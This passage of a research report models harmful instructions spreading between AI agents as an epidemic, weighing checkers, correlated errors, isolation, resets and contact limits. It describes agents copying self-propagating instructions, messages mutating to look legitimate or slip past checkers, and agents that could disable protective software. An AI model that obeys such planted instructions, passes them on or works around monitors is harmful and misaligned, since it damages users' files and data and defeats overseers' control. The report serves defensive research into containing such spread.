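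In one typical test, the share of agents infected at the same time peaked at 74%, compared with 99% without protection. By round 50 it had fallen to 3%, compared with 94% without protection. The inspecting model didn't have to be very accurate, because a protected agent usually saw the harmful image several times and needed to recognise it only once. With one attempt, the model misjudged about 15% of test messages. With 16 protected agents, the peak fell to about 40%.

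The cure ended the outbreak, but 91% of agents in the same test had been infected at least once by round 32. That may be acceptable if an infected agent only says something offensive, but not if it deletes files or leaks a password. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, retested Cowpox with four agents infected at the start and found that the share ever infected often came close to 100%.

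They also point out that the cure makes agents alike, since cured agents keep retrieving the same image. Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the images that protected agents use for cures. A similar method for text would need a correction that agents pass on automatically. If a checker issued a correction by mistake, it would spread too, and an attacker could try to imitate a genuine one.

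Ma and colleagues instead put the protection in every agent. Before each round, an agent simulates conversations between several invented personas. If the personas keep retrieving the same images and giving similar answers, the agent treats itself as infected and removes the suspect images. In their main tests, at most seven of 128 agents (5.5%) ever became infected. The method requires every agent to run the simulated conversations, even when nothing is wrong.

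## What if the checker keeps missing the same thing?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a checker's misses are independent. But a checker that misses a message will probably miss exact copies of it at later hops. Its average catch rate can then be above the required rate while some kinds of misbehaviour spread as if there were no checker.

### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with vaccines. A trial may show that a vaccine prevents 80% of infections without showing how it fails in the rest. The vaccine could be leaky, cutting everyone's risk by 80% at each exposure, or all-or-nothing, protecting 80% of people completely and the other 20% not at all. Lee, Nande and colleagues point out in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (2025) that researchers usually don't know which kind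 they have, because finding out would mean following people through repeated, known exposures.

The two types of protection look the same after one exposure and then diverge. The table gives calculated values for p = 0.5 and a catch rate of 80%.

| Exposures per agent | Affected, leaky protection | Affected, all-or-nothing protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
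| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

Under all-or-nothing protection the share can't go above 20%, because only one agent in five is vulnerable at all.

The difference doesn't affect R, which describes early spread, when hardly anyone has been exposed to the disease twice. For this reason, *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* ignores the distinction when calculating reproduction numbers. The required catch rate is therefore the same for both types, but above the threshold the outbreaks differ in size. Lee and colleagues simulated a disease with an R0 of 2.5, which infected 90% of people without vaccination. When half the population had a vaccine with 60% efficacy, the disease infected 63% of people if the vaccine was leaky and 50% if it was all-or-nothing. Calculations from their model put infections among vaccinated people at about 47% with the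 leaky vaccine and 29% with the all-or-nothing one. The gap was widest when R0 was high and efficacy was around 50%. It disappeared when vaccination ended the outbreak quickly, since few people were then exposed repeatedly.

*Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) shows that leaky protection helps less as exposure increases. In the table above, it prevents 80% of cases among agents with one exposure, but only 12% among agents with twenty, because nearly all of those agents would be affected without protection and most still are with it. Hubs, which read the most, therefore benefit least from a leaky checker. A developer who judged a checker by how many agents ended up affected would also underestimate its catch rate in a busy system.

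Many vaccines probably fall between the two extremes. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* describes vaccines that protect some people partly and others not at all, and vaccines whose strength varies from person to person. A checker's strength varies too, but mostly from message to message.

### Each kind of misbehaviour has its own threshold

This makes a checker's blind spots more dangerous than a vaccine's failures. The people an all-or-nothing vaccine fails to protect are scattered among people it does protect, who limit the disease's spread. When a checker can't recognise a certain kind of message, every agent that relies on it is vulnerable to that kind at once.

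Treat two harmful messages as the same kind if the checker is about equally likely to catch either of them. If s_i is the catch rate for kind i, and R0_i is its reproduction number without checking, then spread dies out only if

(1 − s_i) × R0_i < 1 for every kind i.

A checker can have a high average catch rate and still miss some kinds every time. Suppose R0 is 4 for every kind. A checker that catches 95% of messages, with independent misses, gives R = 0.2, and the average outbreak is 1.25 agents. Now suppose the checker always catches 95% of kinds and never catches the other 5%. If seeds are equally likely to be of any kind, its average catch rate on seeds' messages is still 95%, but the kinds it never catches spread at R = 4. In a random network of 10,000 agents, about 98% of seeds of those kinds would start a large outbreak, and each of these outbreaks would reach about 98% of the agents.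 Averaged over all seeds, including the 95% whose messages are always caught, that is about 480 affected agents per seed.

Even a partial blind spot can let some kinds spread. A checker that catches half of all kinds 99% of the time and the other half 60% of the time has an average catch rate of 79.5%, which is above the 75% that R0 = 4 requires. But the half it catches 60% of the time still spreads at R = 1.6. In the same network, the average seed would affect about 2,100 agents, compared with about six if the checker caught 79.5% of every kind. Raising the 60% to 76% would bring every kind below the threshold, while raising the 99% to 100% would make almost no difference.

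Developers should therefore test a checker on many kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means fewer examples of each. If a checker always misses 5% of kinds, a test with ten randomly chosen kinds has a 60% chance of including none of them, even if it contains a thousand variants of each kind. The developer would need 59 kinds for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even this is optimistic, because developers can't choose kinds at random. They test the kinds they think of, and they probably thought of the same ones when building the checker.

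### What a second checker adds

A second checker helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 70% of harmful messages and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. If they miss exactly the same messages, they still catch only 70%.

Between these extremes, the chance that both miss a message is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The next table shows the calculated results for m = 0.3 and R0 = 4.

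| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Combined catch rate | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.20 |

The second checker is enough to bring R below 1 only if ρ is below about 0.76.

A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee safety either. If each checker always misses 30% of kinds, and the two sets are unrelated, then 9% of kinds get past both checkers every time and spread at R = 4. R is 0.36 only if misses are independent both between checkers and from one message to the next.

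Evidence suggests that language models' errors overlap a lot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. For 349 models on a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

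Using models from different companies helped only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing both checkers with better models could increase the overlap in their errors, even though each would miss less. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

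These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once, which is what matters for two checkers that answer yes or no. A test in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions comes closer. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. If checkers' misses had the same correlation, two 70% checkers would together catch about 77%. The real overlap may be smaller, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings, and an odd rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

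*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger correlations in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that is true of people as well. Forecasting differs a lot from spotting harmful messages, so 0.77 is at best a rough guide to ρ.

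Two types of judge can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster way to grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more reasoning effort. Using the two types in sequence helped little. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared tendencies from training and criteria that leave conventions unstated, but its data can't separate them. Disagreement among the human graders may also explain some of these shared errors, in which case the judges were not always wrong.

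A model may be especially poor at checking the output of related models. Kim and colleagues had leading models judge other models' answers, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. Similarly, when one agent sends another a false claim that the reader would accept, the checker would be more likely to accept it too if it and the reader run on related models.

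R is higher than the average rates imply when the checker misses persuasive messages more often than unpersuasive ones. Suppose each affected agent has ten contacts. Half of the kinds of message are unpersuasive, with p = 0.1, and the checker misses 5% of them. The other half are persuasive, with p = 0.7, and the checker misses 35%. The average p is 0.4 and the average miss rate is 20%, so the simple formula gives R = 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8, but the persuasive half spreads at R = 10 × 0.7 × 0.35 = 2.45.

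A language-model checker is probably better paired with a safeguard that doesn't judge whether text seems harmful. A cap on deliveries, or a rule that agents can't edit their core instruction files, works the same way however convincing a message is. Such safeguards also miss things, but there is less reason to expect them to miss the same things as the language model.

### What survives a hop

As messages spread, the mix also shifts toward the kinds that the checker misses, because any message that reaches the second hop has already got past the checker once. In the earlier example, where the checker catches half of all kinds 99% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, almost all the messages left after one hop are from the second half. The table assumes that seeds are equally likely to come from either half.

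| Hop | Harmful messages from the poorly caught half | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 79.5% |
| Second | 98% | 61% |
| Third | 99.9% | 60% |

If all kinds of message have the same number of readers and the same p, the average miss rate is ⟨m⟩ at the first hop and ⟨m²⟩/⟨m⟩ at the second. The difference is the variance of m divided by ⟨m⟩. The formula for hubs has the same form, because messages that the checker often misses are overrepresented among the messages that spread, just as well-connected agents are overrepresented among the agents that messages reach.

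The catch rate can fall from 79.5% to 61% during an outbreak without the checker breaking or the attacker changing tactics, though a developer might suspect either. The developer can anticipate the drop with little effort by collecting harmful test messages that got past the checker and running them through it again. If misses are independent, the checker should catch these messages at its usual rate. If it catches hardly any, the misses depend on content, and the average catch rate is a poor predictor of the rate at later hops.

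Messages can also change as they spread, but standard epidemic models assume that what spreads stays the same. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) develops a theory for diseases that mutate and for information that people alter before forwarding it. In this theory, the threshold and size of an epidemic depend on which changes are possible as well as on the network. Models that leave out these changes can predict both wrongly.

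A message could get past an otherwise effective checker if an agent rewords it into a form the checker never catches. Suppose R0 is 4 and the checker catches 90% of messages in their original form, so R = 0.4 and outbreaks should die out. Suppose also that each time an affected agent writes to a reader, there is a 1% chance that it rewords the message in this way, and that the new version spreads just as well. About 6% of seeds then lead to an escaped version that takes off. If the checker catches 80% instead, R is 0.8, still below the threshold, but the share of seeds that lead to an escape rises to about 14% because longer outbreaks give agents more chances to reword the message. Extra accuracy is therefore useful even when R is already below 1.

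The assumption that the reworded message spreads as well as the original is doubtful. Experiments with language models give mixed evidence.

### Drift and exact copying between agents

In the chain experiments described earlier, Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to spread ideologies, such as the belief that one country should dominate the world. They followed the chains for up to ten hops and counted an agent as affected if its files were likely to make it pass something on, even if that was no longer the original ideology. They then asked each affected agent questions designed to reveal the ideology.

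In some chains, the message kept spreading just as well while its ideology faded. One message was initially about agents' dependence on American technology, but by the end it was about their dependence on Linux. Another, about AI rights, lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds recognising one another. Agents retold the message in their own words, often in a form more acceptable to other agents, and merged it with the default text in their core instruction files.

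A checker that looked for the ideology would have found less of it at each hop, even though the message was spreading just as well. In these cases the drift also removed much of the harm. A checker that looked for the request to pass something on should have stayed effective for longer, because a message without that request would have stopped spreading. Developers can't always find a feature that a message needs in order to spread, but when there is one, it is a better target than the harmful content.

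The researchers used an automated search to find messages that kept their ideology as agents passed them on. The successful messages told each agent to copy some or all of the text word for word. Messages that asked for a specific action, such as installing a program, also relied on exact copying, which helps explain why their transmission rate stayed steady from hop to hop. Exact copying makes a checker's misses repeat, but it also lets a developer who finds one copy search for the rest.

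Copying was not always exact, and Papadopoulos and colleagues used longer chains to see whether the errors mattered. They ran four action messages for 20 hops, with 20 conversations at each hop, and deleted every file except the core instruction file between hops. All four messages survived. Two accumulated changes, while in the other two most changes soon disappeared. The researchers then tested each version present at the end in 50 conversations with fresh agents. For the two messages that had changed most, some new versions spread better than the original.

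One surviving version credited the instructions to a named agent, which made them look more legitimate. Another carried a growing list of the agents that had passed it on. A third changed an order to execute something immediately into advice to run it if the agent didn't already have it. Changes like the last one could plausibly fool a checker as well as a reader, since they remove the pressure that makes a message look suspicious.

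However, this is weak evidence about checkers because the chains didn't contain any. Selection favoured versions that persuaded agents, and any effect on detection would have been accidental. The improvement is also uncertain because, with 50 conversations per version, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could be chance, and the highest-scoring of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

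The failed search for messages that could get past a written warning is more directly relevant. As described earlier, none of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one hop. The only re-evolved version of the cryptocurrency advertisement that spread one hop did so in about 5% of conversations. It presented its instructions as a practical tip about surviving memory loss and was much vaguer about passing them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that these messages spread only if the instruction to pass them on is explicit and central, so hiding it also stops the spread. Unlike in the calculation above, evading the check greatly reduced a message's ability to spread. The reduction may be much smaller for a false claim or a useful shortcut, which agents pass on without an instruction.

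### Could imperfect checking make misbehaviour more harmful?

Some biologists have argued that imperfect vaccines can make diseases deadlier. A disease that kills its host quickly has little time to spread, which normally limits how deadly it becomes. *Imperfect vaccines and the evolution of pathogen virulence* (Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2001) models vaccines that slow a pathogen's growth or reduce its toxicity without stopping it from spreading. Because vaccinated hosts survive, deadlier strains can spread among them, and unvaccinated hosts then suffer more. In one simulation with 90% of hosts vaccinated, the death rate from infection favoured by natural selection nearly tripled, from 0.0153 to 0.0418.

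*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens. The standard vaccines keep birds alive but let them catch and spread the virus. The researchers infected groups of ten birds and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains killed all the unvaccinated infected birds within ten days, before they could infect any of their companions. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died.

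The experiment shows that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation, but Read and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show vaccination created them. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points to crowded, large-scale farming, and the disease did become much worse in the 1960s, before the first vaccines arrived in 1970. There is also some evidence that vaccination can make the disease less harmful to the birds that catch it. In *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, birds that caught the virus from vaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill than those that caught it from unvaccinated ones, apparently because they received a smaller dose.

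Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, doubt that Marek's disease is typical. Chicken farms vaccinate almost every bird, the birds live short lives in crowded houses, and the virus spreads through dust even after its host has died. Several human vaccines have been in use for almost a century without a major increase in the virulence of the diseases they target. For many human infections, death is too rare to limit their spread much, so preventing deaths wouldn't change which strains do best.

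Their other main objection is that the 2001 model left out escape, in which a pathogen changes so that the immune system no longer recognises it. Microbes usually overcome drugs by escaping them rather than by growing faster, and the best-documented responses to immunity are also escapes. An escaped strain is no worse than the original for a host that had no protection. By analogy, we should expect checking to select for misbehaviour that is harder to detect, but not necessarily more harmful.

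Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues found in *Imperfect vaccination* that vaccines that block infection select against virulence, while those that only slow the pathogen's growth select for it. A checker that stops messages before agents read them is like a vaccine that blocks infection, so the mechanism behind Marek's disease gives little reason to worry about this kind of checker.

A checker that blocks harmful actions but leaves the agent running is closer to the chicken vaccine. Without the checker, somebody would soon notice an agent deleting files and shut it down. With it, the files survive, but the agent may keep writing to other agents. Suppose p is 0.4 and visible damage leads to a shutdown after one contact. R is then 0.4. If the checker prevents the damage and the agent makes ten contacts, R is 4. Agents elsewhere that don't have the checker, which are in the position of the unvaccinated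 chickens, could then receive the instruction and carry it out. To avoid this, whoever runs the system has to treat a blocked action as a sign that the agent is affected, and deal with the agent as well as the action.

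## What should happen after a catch?

When a checker catches a harmful message, it can block the message and leave the sender running. It can also trigger a stronger response, such as isolating the sender so it can no longer write to other agents, or resetting the sender to a clean state and letting it return to work. The choice of response can greatly change the required catch rate.

### Blocking the message

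Suppose an affected agent runs for M rounds and sends one message to k new readers in each. Without a checker, an average of pk readers adopt the misbehaviour per round. If the checker only blocks messages, then

R = M × pk × (1 − s).

Zhang and colleagues got their highest R0, 4.2, by assuming that each affected agent meets five others in a cycle of interaction and affects each with probability 0.84. That figure covers a single cycle. If the agent keeps affecting others at that rate for ten cycles and meets five new agents each time, R0 is 42, and the required catch rate rises from 76% to 97.6%.

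The required catch rate would still be 97.4% even if the agent wrote to the same five readers for ten rounds, because near the threshold few readers receive the harmful message more than once.

### Isolating the sender

Now suppose that the first catch also isolates the sender. The agent affects others only in the rounds before that catch. The chance that the checker misses the first message is 1 − s, the chance that it misses the first two is (1 − s)², and so on. These add up to an average of (1 − s)/s missed rounds, so

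R = pk × (1 − s)/s,

and the required catch rate is

s = pk/(1 + pk).

At pk = 4.2 this is about 81%, however long the agent would otherwise have run. The table compares the two responses.

| Rounds the agent would run | Required catch rate, blocking only | Required catch rate, isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 81% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 81% |

With ten rounds, R is 4.2 if a 90% checker only blocks the messages it catches, and 0.47 if it also isolates the agents that sent them. Each further message from an affected agent can spread the misbehaviour, but with isolation it also gives the checker another chance to stop that agent permanently.

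The required rate is lower still when each message has one reader and the checker inspects every message separately. It is then p/(1 + p), which is 46% at p = 0.84 and can't exceed 50%. Even if every reader adopts what it receives, a checker with a 50% catch rate is as likely to stop the agent at each message as to let it affect one more reader. When a post has five readers, a single missed check exposes all five. A developer could therefore lower the required rate by making agents write to their readers one at a time, with each check finishing before the next message goes out. This wouldn't help much if the agent sent the same text five times and the checker missed it every time.

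The calculation assumes that the checker inspects one message per round, that its misses are independent and that isolation is immediate. If the checker can't recognise a message at all, it never isolates the sender, and R for that message is still 42. Isolation also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one stops an agent's work as well as blocking a message.

### What delay does

Isolation may take time, for example if a person has to approve it. Suppose it takes effect some rounds after the first catch, and the checker continues to inspect the agent's messages in the meantime. With a delay of d rounds,

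R = pk × (1 − s) × (1/s + d).

The table shows the calculated catch rate required at pk = 4.2 for an agent that would otherwise run indefinitely.

| Delay before isolation | Required catch rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| 1 round | 89% |
| 2 rounds | 92% |
| 5 rounds | 96% |

A delay of five rounds therefore removes most of the benefit of isolation. If the agent's messages go through unchecked during the delay, a single round adds 4.2 affected agents, and no catch rate is high enough to bring R below 1. The same is true if the checker reads messages only after delivery, because even a perfect checker then acts after the first round of readers has seen the message. Reviewing logs afterwards can bring R below 1 only if pk is already below 1.

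A similar limit applies to internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, point out that a worm still grows exponentially if an infected machine finds more than one victim, on average, before a defence halts it. Their method could stop a machine after fewer than ten attempts to contact others, because worms of this kind try addresses more or less at random and most attempts fail, which makes them easy to distinguish from normal traffic. An affected AI agent, by contrast, usually writes to agents that were going to read its messages anyway, so a checker has to judge the content.

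Weaver and colleagues also recommended building the defence into the network, because a worm can switch off protective software on a machine it controls. Many agents can run commands and edit files, so it makes sense to keep the checker and the means of isolation out of their reach.

How much time a defence has depends on how fast the misbehaviour spreads. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated the Code-Red worm, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in 2001. They compared two defences:

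- Blacklisting, in which all other machines ignore an infected machine once its address is known. This is a form of isolation.
- Content filtering, in which every machine blocks any message that matches a known signature of the worm.

Blacklisting kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours if the defence reacted within 20 minutes. The limit was 20 minutes because an infected machine needed about that long to find a victim, as it tried ten addresses per second and only about one address in 12,000 was vulnerable. With a slower reaction, each infected machine would infect more than one other before being isolated, and the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine.

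A person who takes 20 minutes to respond to an alarm would probably be too late to stop misbehaviour from spreading between agents. In the first three hours of the July message board, each agent posted about once every eight minutes on average, and a single post could reach many readers.

Content filtering gave defenders up to two hours to react, because one detection could block every copy of the worm. A checker could do the same for agents by adding each harmful message it catches to a shared list. This would work best for messages that agents copy word for word. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its form in every copy, filtering would be no better than blacklisting.

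Filtering also has to cover nearly every route. In one simulation, the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, leaving only 0.3% of paths open. A worm that made 100 attempts per second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, even when the defence reacted in under a second. Each infected machine was calculated to find around 700 vulnerable machines in a day, so it would still reach about two through the open paths. Under the formula for blocking, agents that keep running after a catch pose the same risk.

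### Letting isolated agents back in

Isolation can be temporary. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposed isolating a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short time, even if nobody has inspected it. A false alarm then does less harm, so the defence can react to weaker signs of infection. If infected machines are caught at rate λ and each isolation lasts a time T, they spend a fraction λT/(1 + λT) of their time isolated.

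Zou and colleagues show that short isolation slows a worm and raises its epidemic threshold, but isolation does not clean the machine. An agent that runs freely for two rounds and is then isolated for eight is cut off from the network 80% of the time. At pk = 4.2, it would still affect about eight others during its two free rounds if nothing blocked its messages. Short isolation therefore mainly provides time to inspect or reset the agent before its release.

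### Checking often or checking accurately

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists faced a similar choice between a slow, sensitive test and a quick, less sensitive one. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, simulated regular testing followed by isolation. The less sensitive test needed about 100 times as much virus to give a positive result, but the two tests performed almost equally well. Testing frequency mattered far more. Weekly testing removed 62% to 66% of people's total infectiousness, compared with 45% to 47% for testing every two weeks.

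Delays in reporting results made testing much less effective. In one simulated infection, a positive test on day 6 prevented 65% of the person's infectiousness if the result came back at once, but only 31% if it came back two days later. This should apply to agents too, since an affected agent can keep writing until the verdict arrives.

The finding about sensitivity doesn't carry over to agent networks so easily. The amount of virus in the body grows so quickly that the less sensitive test detects an infection only about a day later than the more sensitive one, and people are barely infectious before then. A harmful message has no such early stage, because it can affect a reader the first time an agent sends it. A checker that misses it also won't necessarily be more likely to catch it a day later.

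*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies* uses sensitivity in a sense closer to the catch rate, as the share of infected people who test positive. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies* modelled a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day semester, with these results:

| Testing | Infections, 70% sensitivity | Infections, 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 162 | 149 |
| Every week | 1,840 | 1,118 |

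Testing daily with the less accurate test led to far fewer infections than testing weekly with the more accurate one. Better accuracy made a large difference only when testing was infrequent.

We can calculate the same trade-off for agents. Suppose a checker inspects a random share f of rounds and isolates any agent it catches. It then catches an affected agent with probability fs in each round, and R falls to 1 when

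f × s = pk/(1 + pk).

Frequency and accuracy therefore count equally. If pk is 0.1 per round, their product has to be at least about 9%. A perfect checker that inspects one round in ten is enough, and so is a checker that catches half of harmful messages and inspects one round in five. A cheap checker can match an expensive one if it runs often enough and its misses are independent. But if pk is 4.2, even a perfect checker has to inspect 81% of rounds, which leaves little room to save money by sampling.

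### Limiting how many readers an agent reaches

A developer can also limit spread without detecting anything, by stopping each agent after a fixed number of contacts. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi showed in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* that a worm that tries addresses at random is certain to die out if and only if each infected machine tries at most 1/p addresses, where p is the share of addresses that are vulnerable. For the Code-Red worm, that limit is 11,930 addresses.

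The limit applies to a machine's total number of contacts, so it also stops worms that spread slowly to avoid attention. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline for a thorough check, then returns with its count reset to zero. In simulations that started with ten infected machines, a limit of 10,000 addresses kept the total number infected below about 150 in 95% of runs.

The limit would hardly have affected normal users. Of 1,645 machines at a research laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 addresses in 30 days, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

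A limit of this kind would restrict agents much more than worms. Nearly all of a worm's attempts go to addresses it can't infect, whereas an agent's readers may all be susceptible. At the 55% transmission probability from the chain experiments, 1/p is only 1.8 readers.

The limit is more practical when combined with a checker. If the checker blocks a share s of harmful messages, an agent can reach 1/[p(1 − s)] readers between resets before R exceeds 1. At p = 0.55, the limit is 18 readers if the checker blocks 90% of harmful messages and 36 if it blocks 95%. For messages that the checker always misses, the limit is still 1.8 readers.

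The thorough check that Sellke and colleagues propose also has to find infections that routine defences miss. For agents, a reset at the limit may be easier than a check, because nobody has to recognise the misbehaviour.

### What a reset has to clear

If a reset follows the first catch immediately and works, it stops early spread as well as isolation does, so the required catch rate at pk = 4.2 is again 81%. A reset also lets the agent go back to work. But clearing an agent's context may not be enough, since the messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested survived in agents' files.

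*Safe to Resume?* (2026) models rollback, a fuller reset that returns parts of an agent system to an earlier checkpoint. Depending on the system, the saved state can include conversation history, files, permissions and progress on a task. Rollback doesn't undo changes in the outside world. If an affected agent has posted on an outside message board, the post stays there, and the agent may read it again after the reset. The checkpoint must also date from before the agent became affected, which can be hard to establish if the checker missed the first few messages.

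*PropGuard* (2026) is one of two recent methods that try to repair a team of agents while it works. It looks for the agent where the contamination began, cleans the contaminated part of that agent's state, has it write a new response, and replays the later steps from there. Replaying those steps could also correct agents further along the chain, which would stay affected if only the source were reset.

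*INFA-Guard* (2026) instead distinguishes attacking agents from those that picked up the misbehaviour. It replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's memory, and removes harmful content from the replies of affected agents. All connections between agents stay in place. If the method failed to detect that the copied agent was affected, the replacement would presumably be affected too.

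There is little evidence on how often such repairs work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works dealt with recovery. None reported how often recovery succeeded, how much of the agent's state was lost or what resources recovery used.

Failed resets raise the required catch rate, because the agent returns to work still affected and the checker has to catch it again. At pk = 4.2, the calculated rate rises from 81% to 84% if one reset in five fails, and to 89% if half fail. A moderately unreliable reset is therefore still far better than only blocking messages, provided it doesn't always fail in the same cases.

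### When agents can be affected again

A successful reset usually leaves the agent as susceptible as before. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their model of agent sessions. They treat both isolation and reset as recovery. They calculate R0 as the rate at which an affected session passes on work, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the misbehaviour and divided by the recovery rate. Doubling the recovery rate therefore halves R0.

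Above the threshold, resets lead to a steady level of misbehaviour, as cleaning did in the IBM virus simulations. If all agents have similar numbers of contacts, the share affected at that point is about

1 − 1/R.

Suppose R is 4 when agents are reset after an average of four hours, so about 75% of them are affected at any time. Resetting them after two hours lowers R to 2, but half of the agents are still affected. Resetting them after just under one hour ends the spread. A developer who halved the reset time and saw only a modest improvement might wrongly conclude that faster resets don't work.

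If caught agents were permanently isolated, an outbreak at R = 2 in a large random network would affect about 80% of agents and then end, because too few susceptible agents would remain. With resets, only half of the agents would be affected at any one time, but the misbehaviour would continue for as long as the system ran.

Zhang and colleagues projected that, among 40,000 agents with five contacts per cycle, clearing half of the affected agents each cycle would still leave 37% to 58% affected, depending on the model. To stop the spread in the most susceptible model, the clearing rate would have to reach a calculated 81% per cycle. Isolation requires the same catch rate, because in both cases each affected agent becomes 1 + pk affected agents per cycle, including itself, and the response has to remove enough of them to bring the number back to one. Clearing half of the affected agents each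 cycle would be enough if a checker also blocked 76% of harmful messages.

Ma and colleagues derive a similar condition for agents that chat in random pairs. The infected share keeps rising if an infected agent is more than twice as likely to pass on the infection in a chat as it is to recover.

For networks with hubs, the recovery rate must exceed the transmission rate times the spectral radius. This follows from the reinfection threshold given earlier, which *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) also uses. A checker that blocks a share s of harmful messages multiplies the transmission rate by 1 − s, so blocking 75% of them cuts the necessary recovery rate to a quarter.

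A similar condition is enough to keep outbreaks small when recovery is lasting. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié prove in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that a small initial infection stays small if cured machines become immune and the ratio of cure rate to infection rate exceeds the spectral radius. With lasting recovery, slower resets may also be enough.

Agents can have different reset schedules. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a condition for agents that recover at different rates. It uses the matrix of links multiplied by the transmission rate, with each agent's recovery rate subtracted on the diagonal. The spread dies out if no eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has a positive real part.

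Suppose a supervisor exchanges messages with 100 workers that don't write to one another, and misbehaviour crosses each link at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The network's spectral radius is 10, so if every agent has the same schedule, each needs a reset about once an hour, or 101 resets an hour in total. By calculation, resetting the supervisor every 15 minutes and each worker every four hours would work just as well, with only 29 resets an hour. Resetting the supervisor often helps so much because misbehaviour can pass between workers only through it, though the frequent resets would interrupt its work.

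Developers may also be able to make recovery last, for example by adding a warning like the one from the chain experiments to an agent's core file during the reset. Removing the harmful message from shared folders and boards would also help, but perhaps not for long if agents still have a reason to recreate it, as they did with the July message board.

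## How accurate are existing checkers, and what do false alarms cost?

The required catch rates calculated so far are shares of individual messages. Developers of checkers rarely publish that figure and more often report how many attacks on a whole team succeeded, or how many agents misbehaved by the end of a run. Neither number can be used as s in R = R0 × (1 − s).

We need to know how an attack works to convert a checker's per-run score into a per-message score. Suppose a checker stops five out of six attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and its misses are independent. If each attack needs two messages to get through, the checker has to catch about 59% of messages. If the attacker can send two messages and needs only one to get through, it has to catch about 91%.

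### Scores for messages

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few catch rates for messages, 99.0%. Before a message reaches an agent, the checker adds it to a simulation of the team, in which a neural network estimates how the message would change each agent's state. The researchers trained the simulation only on harmless runs, so it reproduces normal states well and unusual ones badly. The checker flags any message that leads to an unusually large error.

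The test used teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents to answer questions from the PoisonRAG test set, in which an attacker plants false information in the material that agents draw on. About 98.4% of the checker's alarms were correct. If three in eight messages were harmful, matching the three attacks per team of eight, its false-alarm rate would be about 1%.

A 99% catch rate would keep R below 1 for any R0 up to about 100. But the harmful messages in this test came from outside the team, and an affected agent might word them differently. The checker also seems weaker against other attacks. It cut the success rate of poisoned information from 51% to 3%, but it cut that of prompt injection, where misleading text steers an agent off its task, only from 19% to 8%. Some of that 8% may be ordinary mistakes, since the prompt-injection test counted wrong answers to maths problems as successful attacks.

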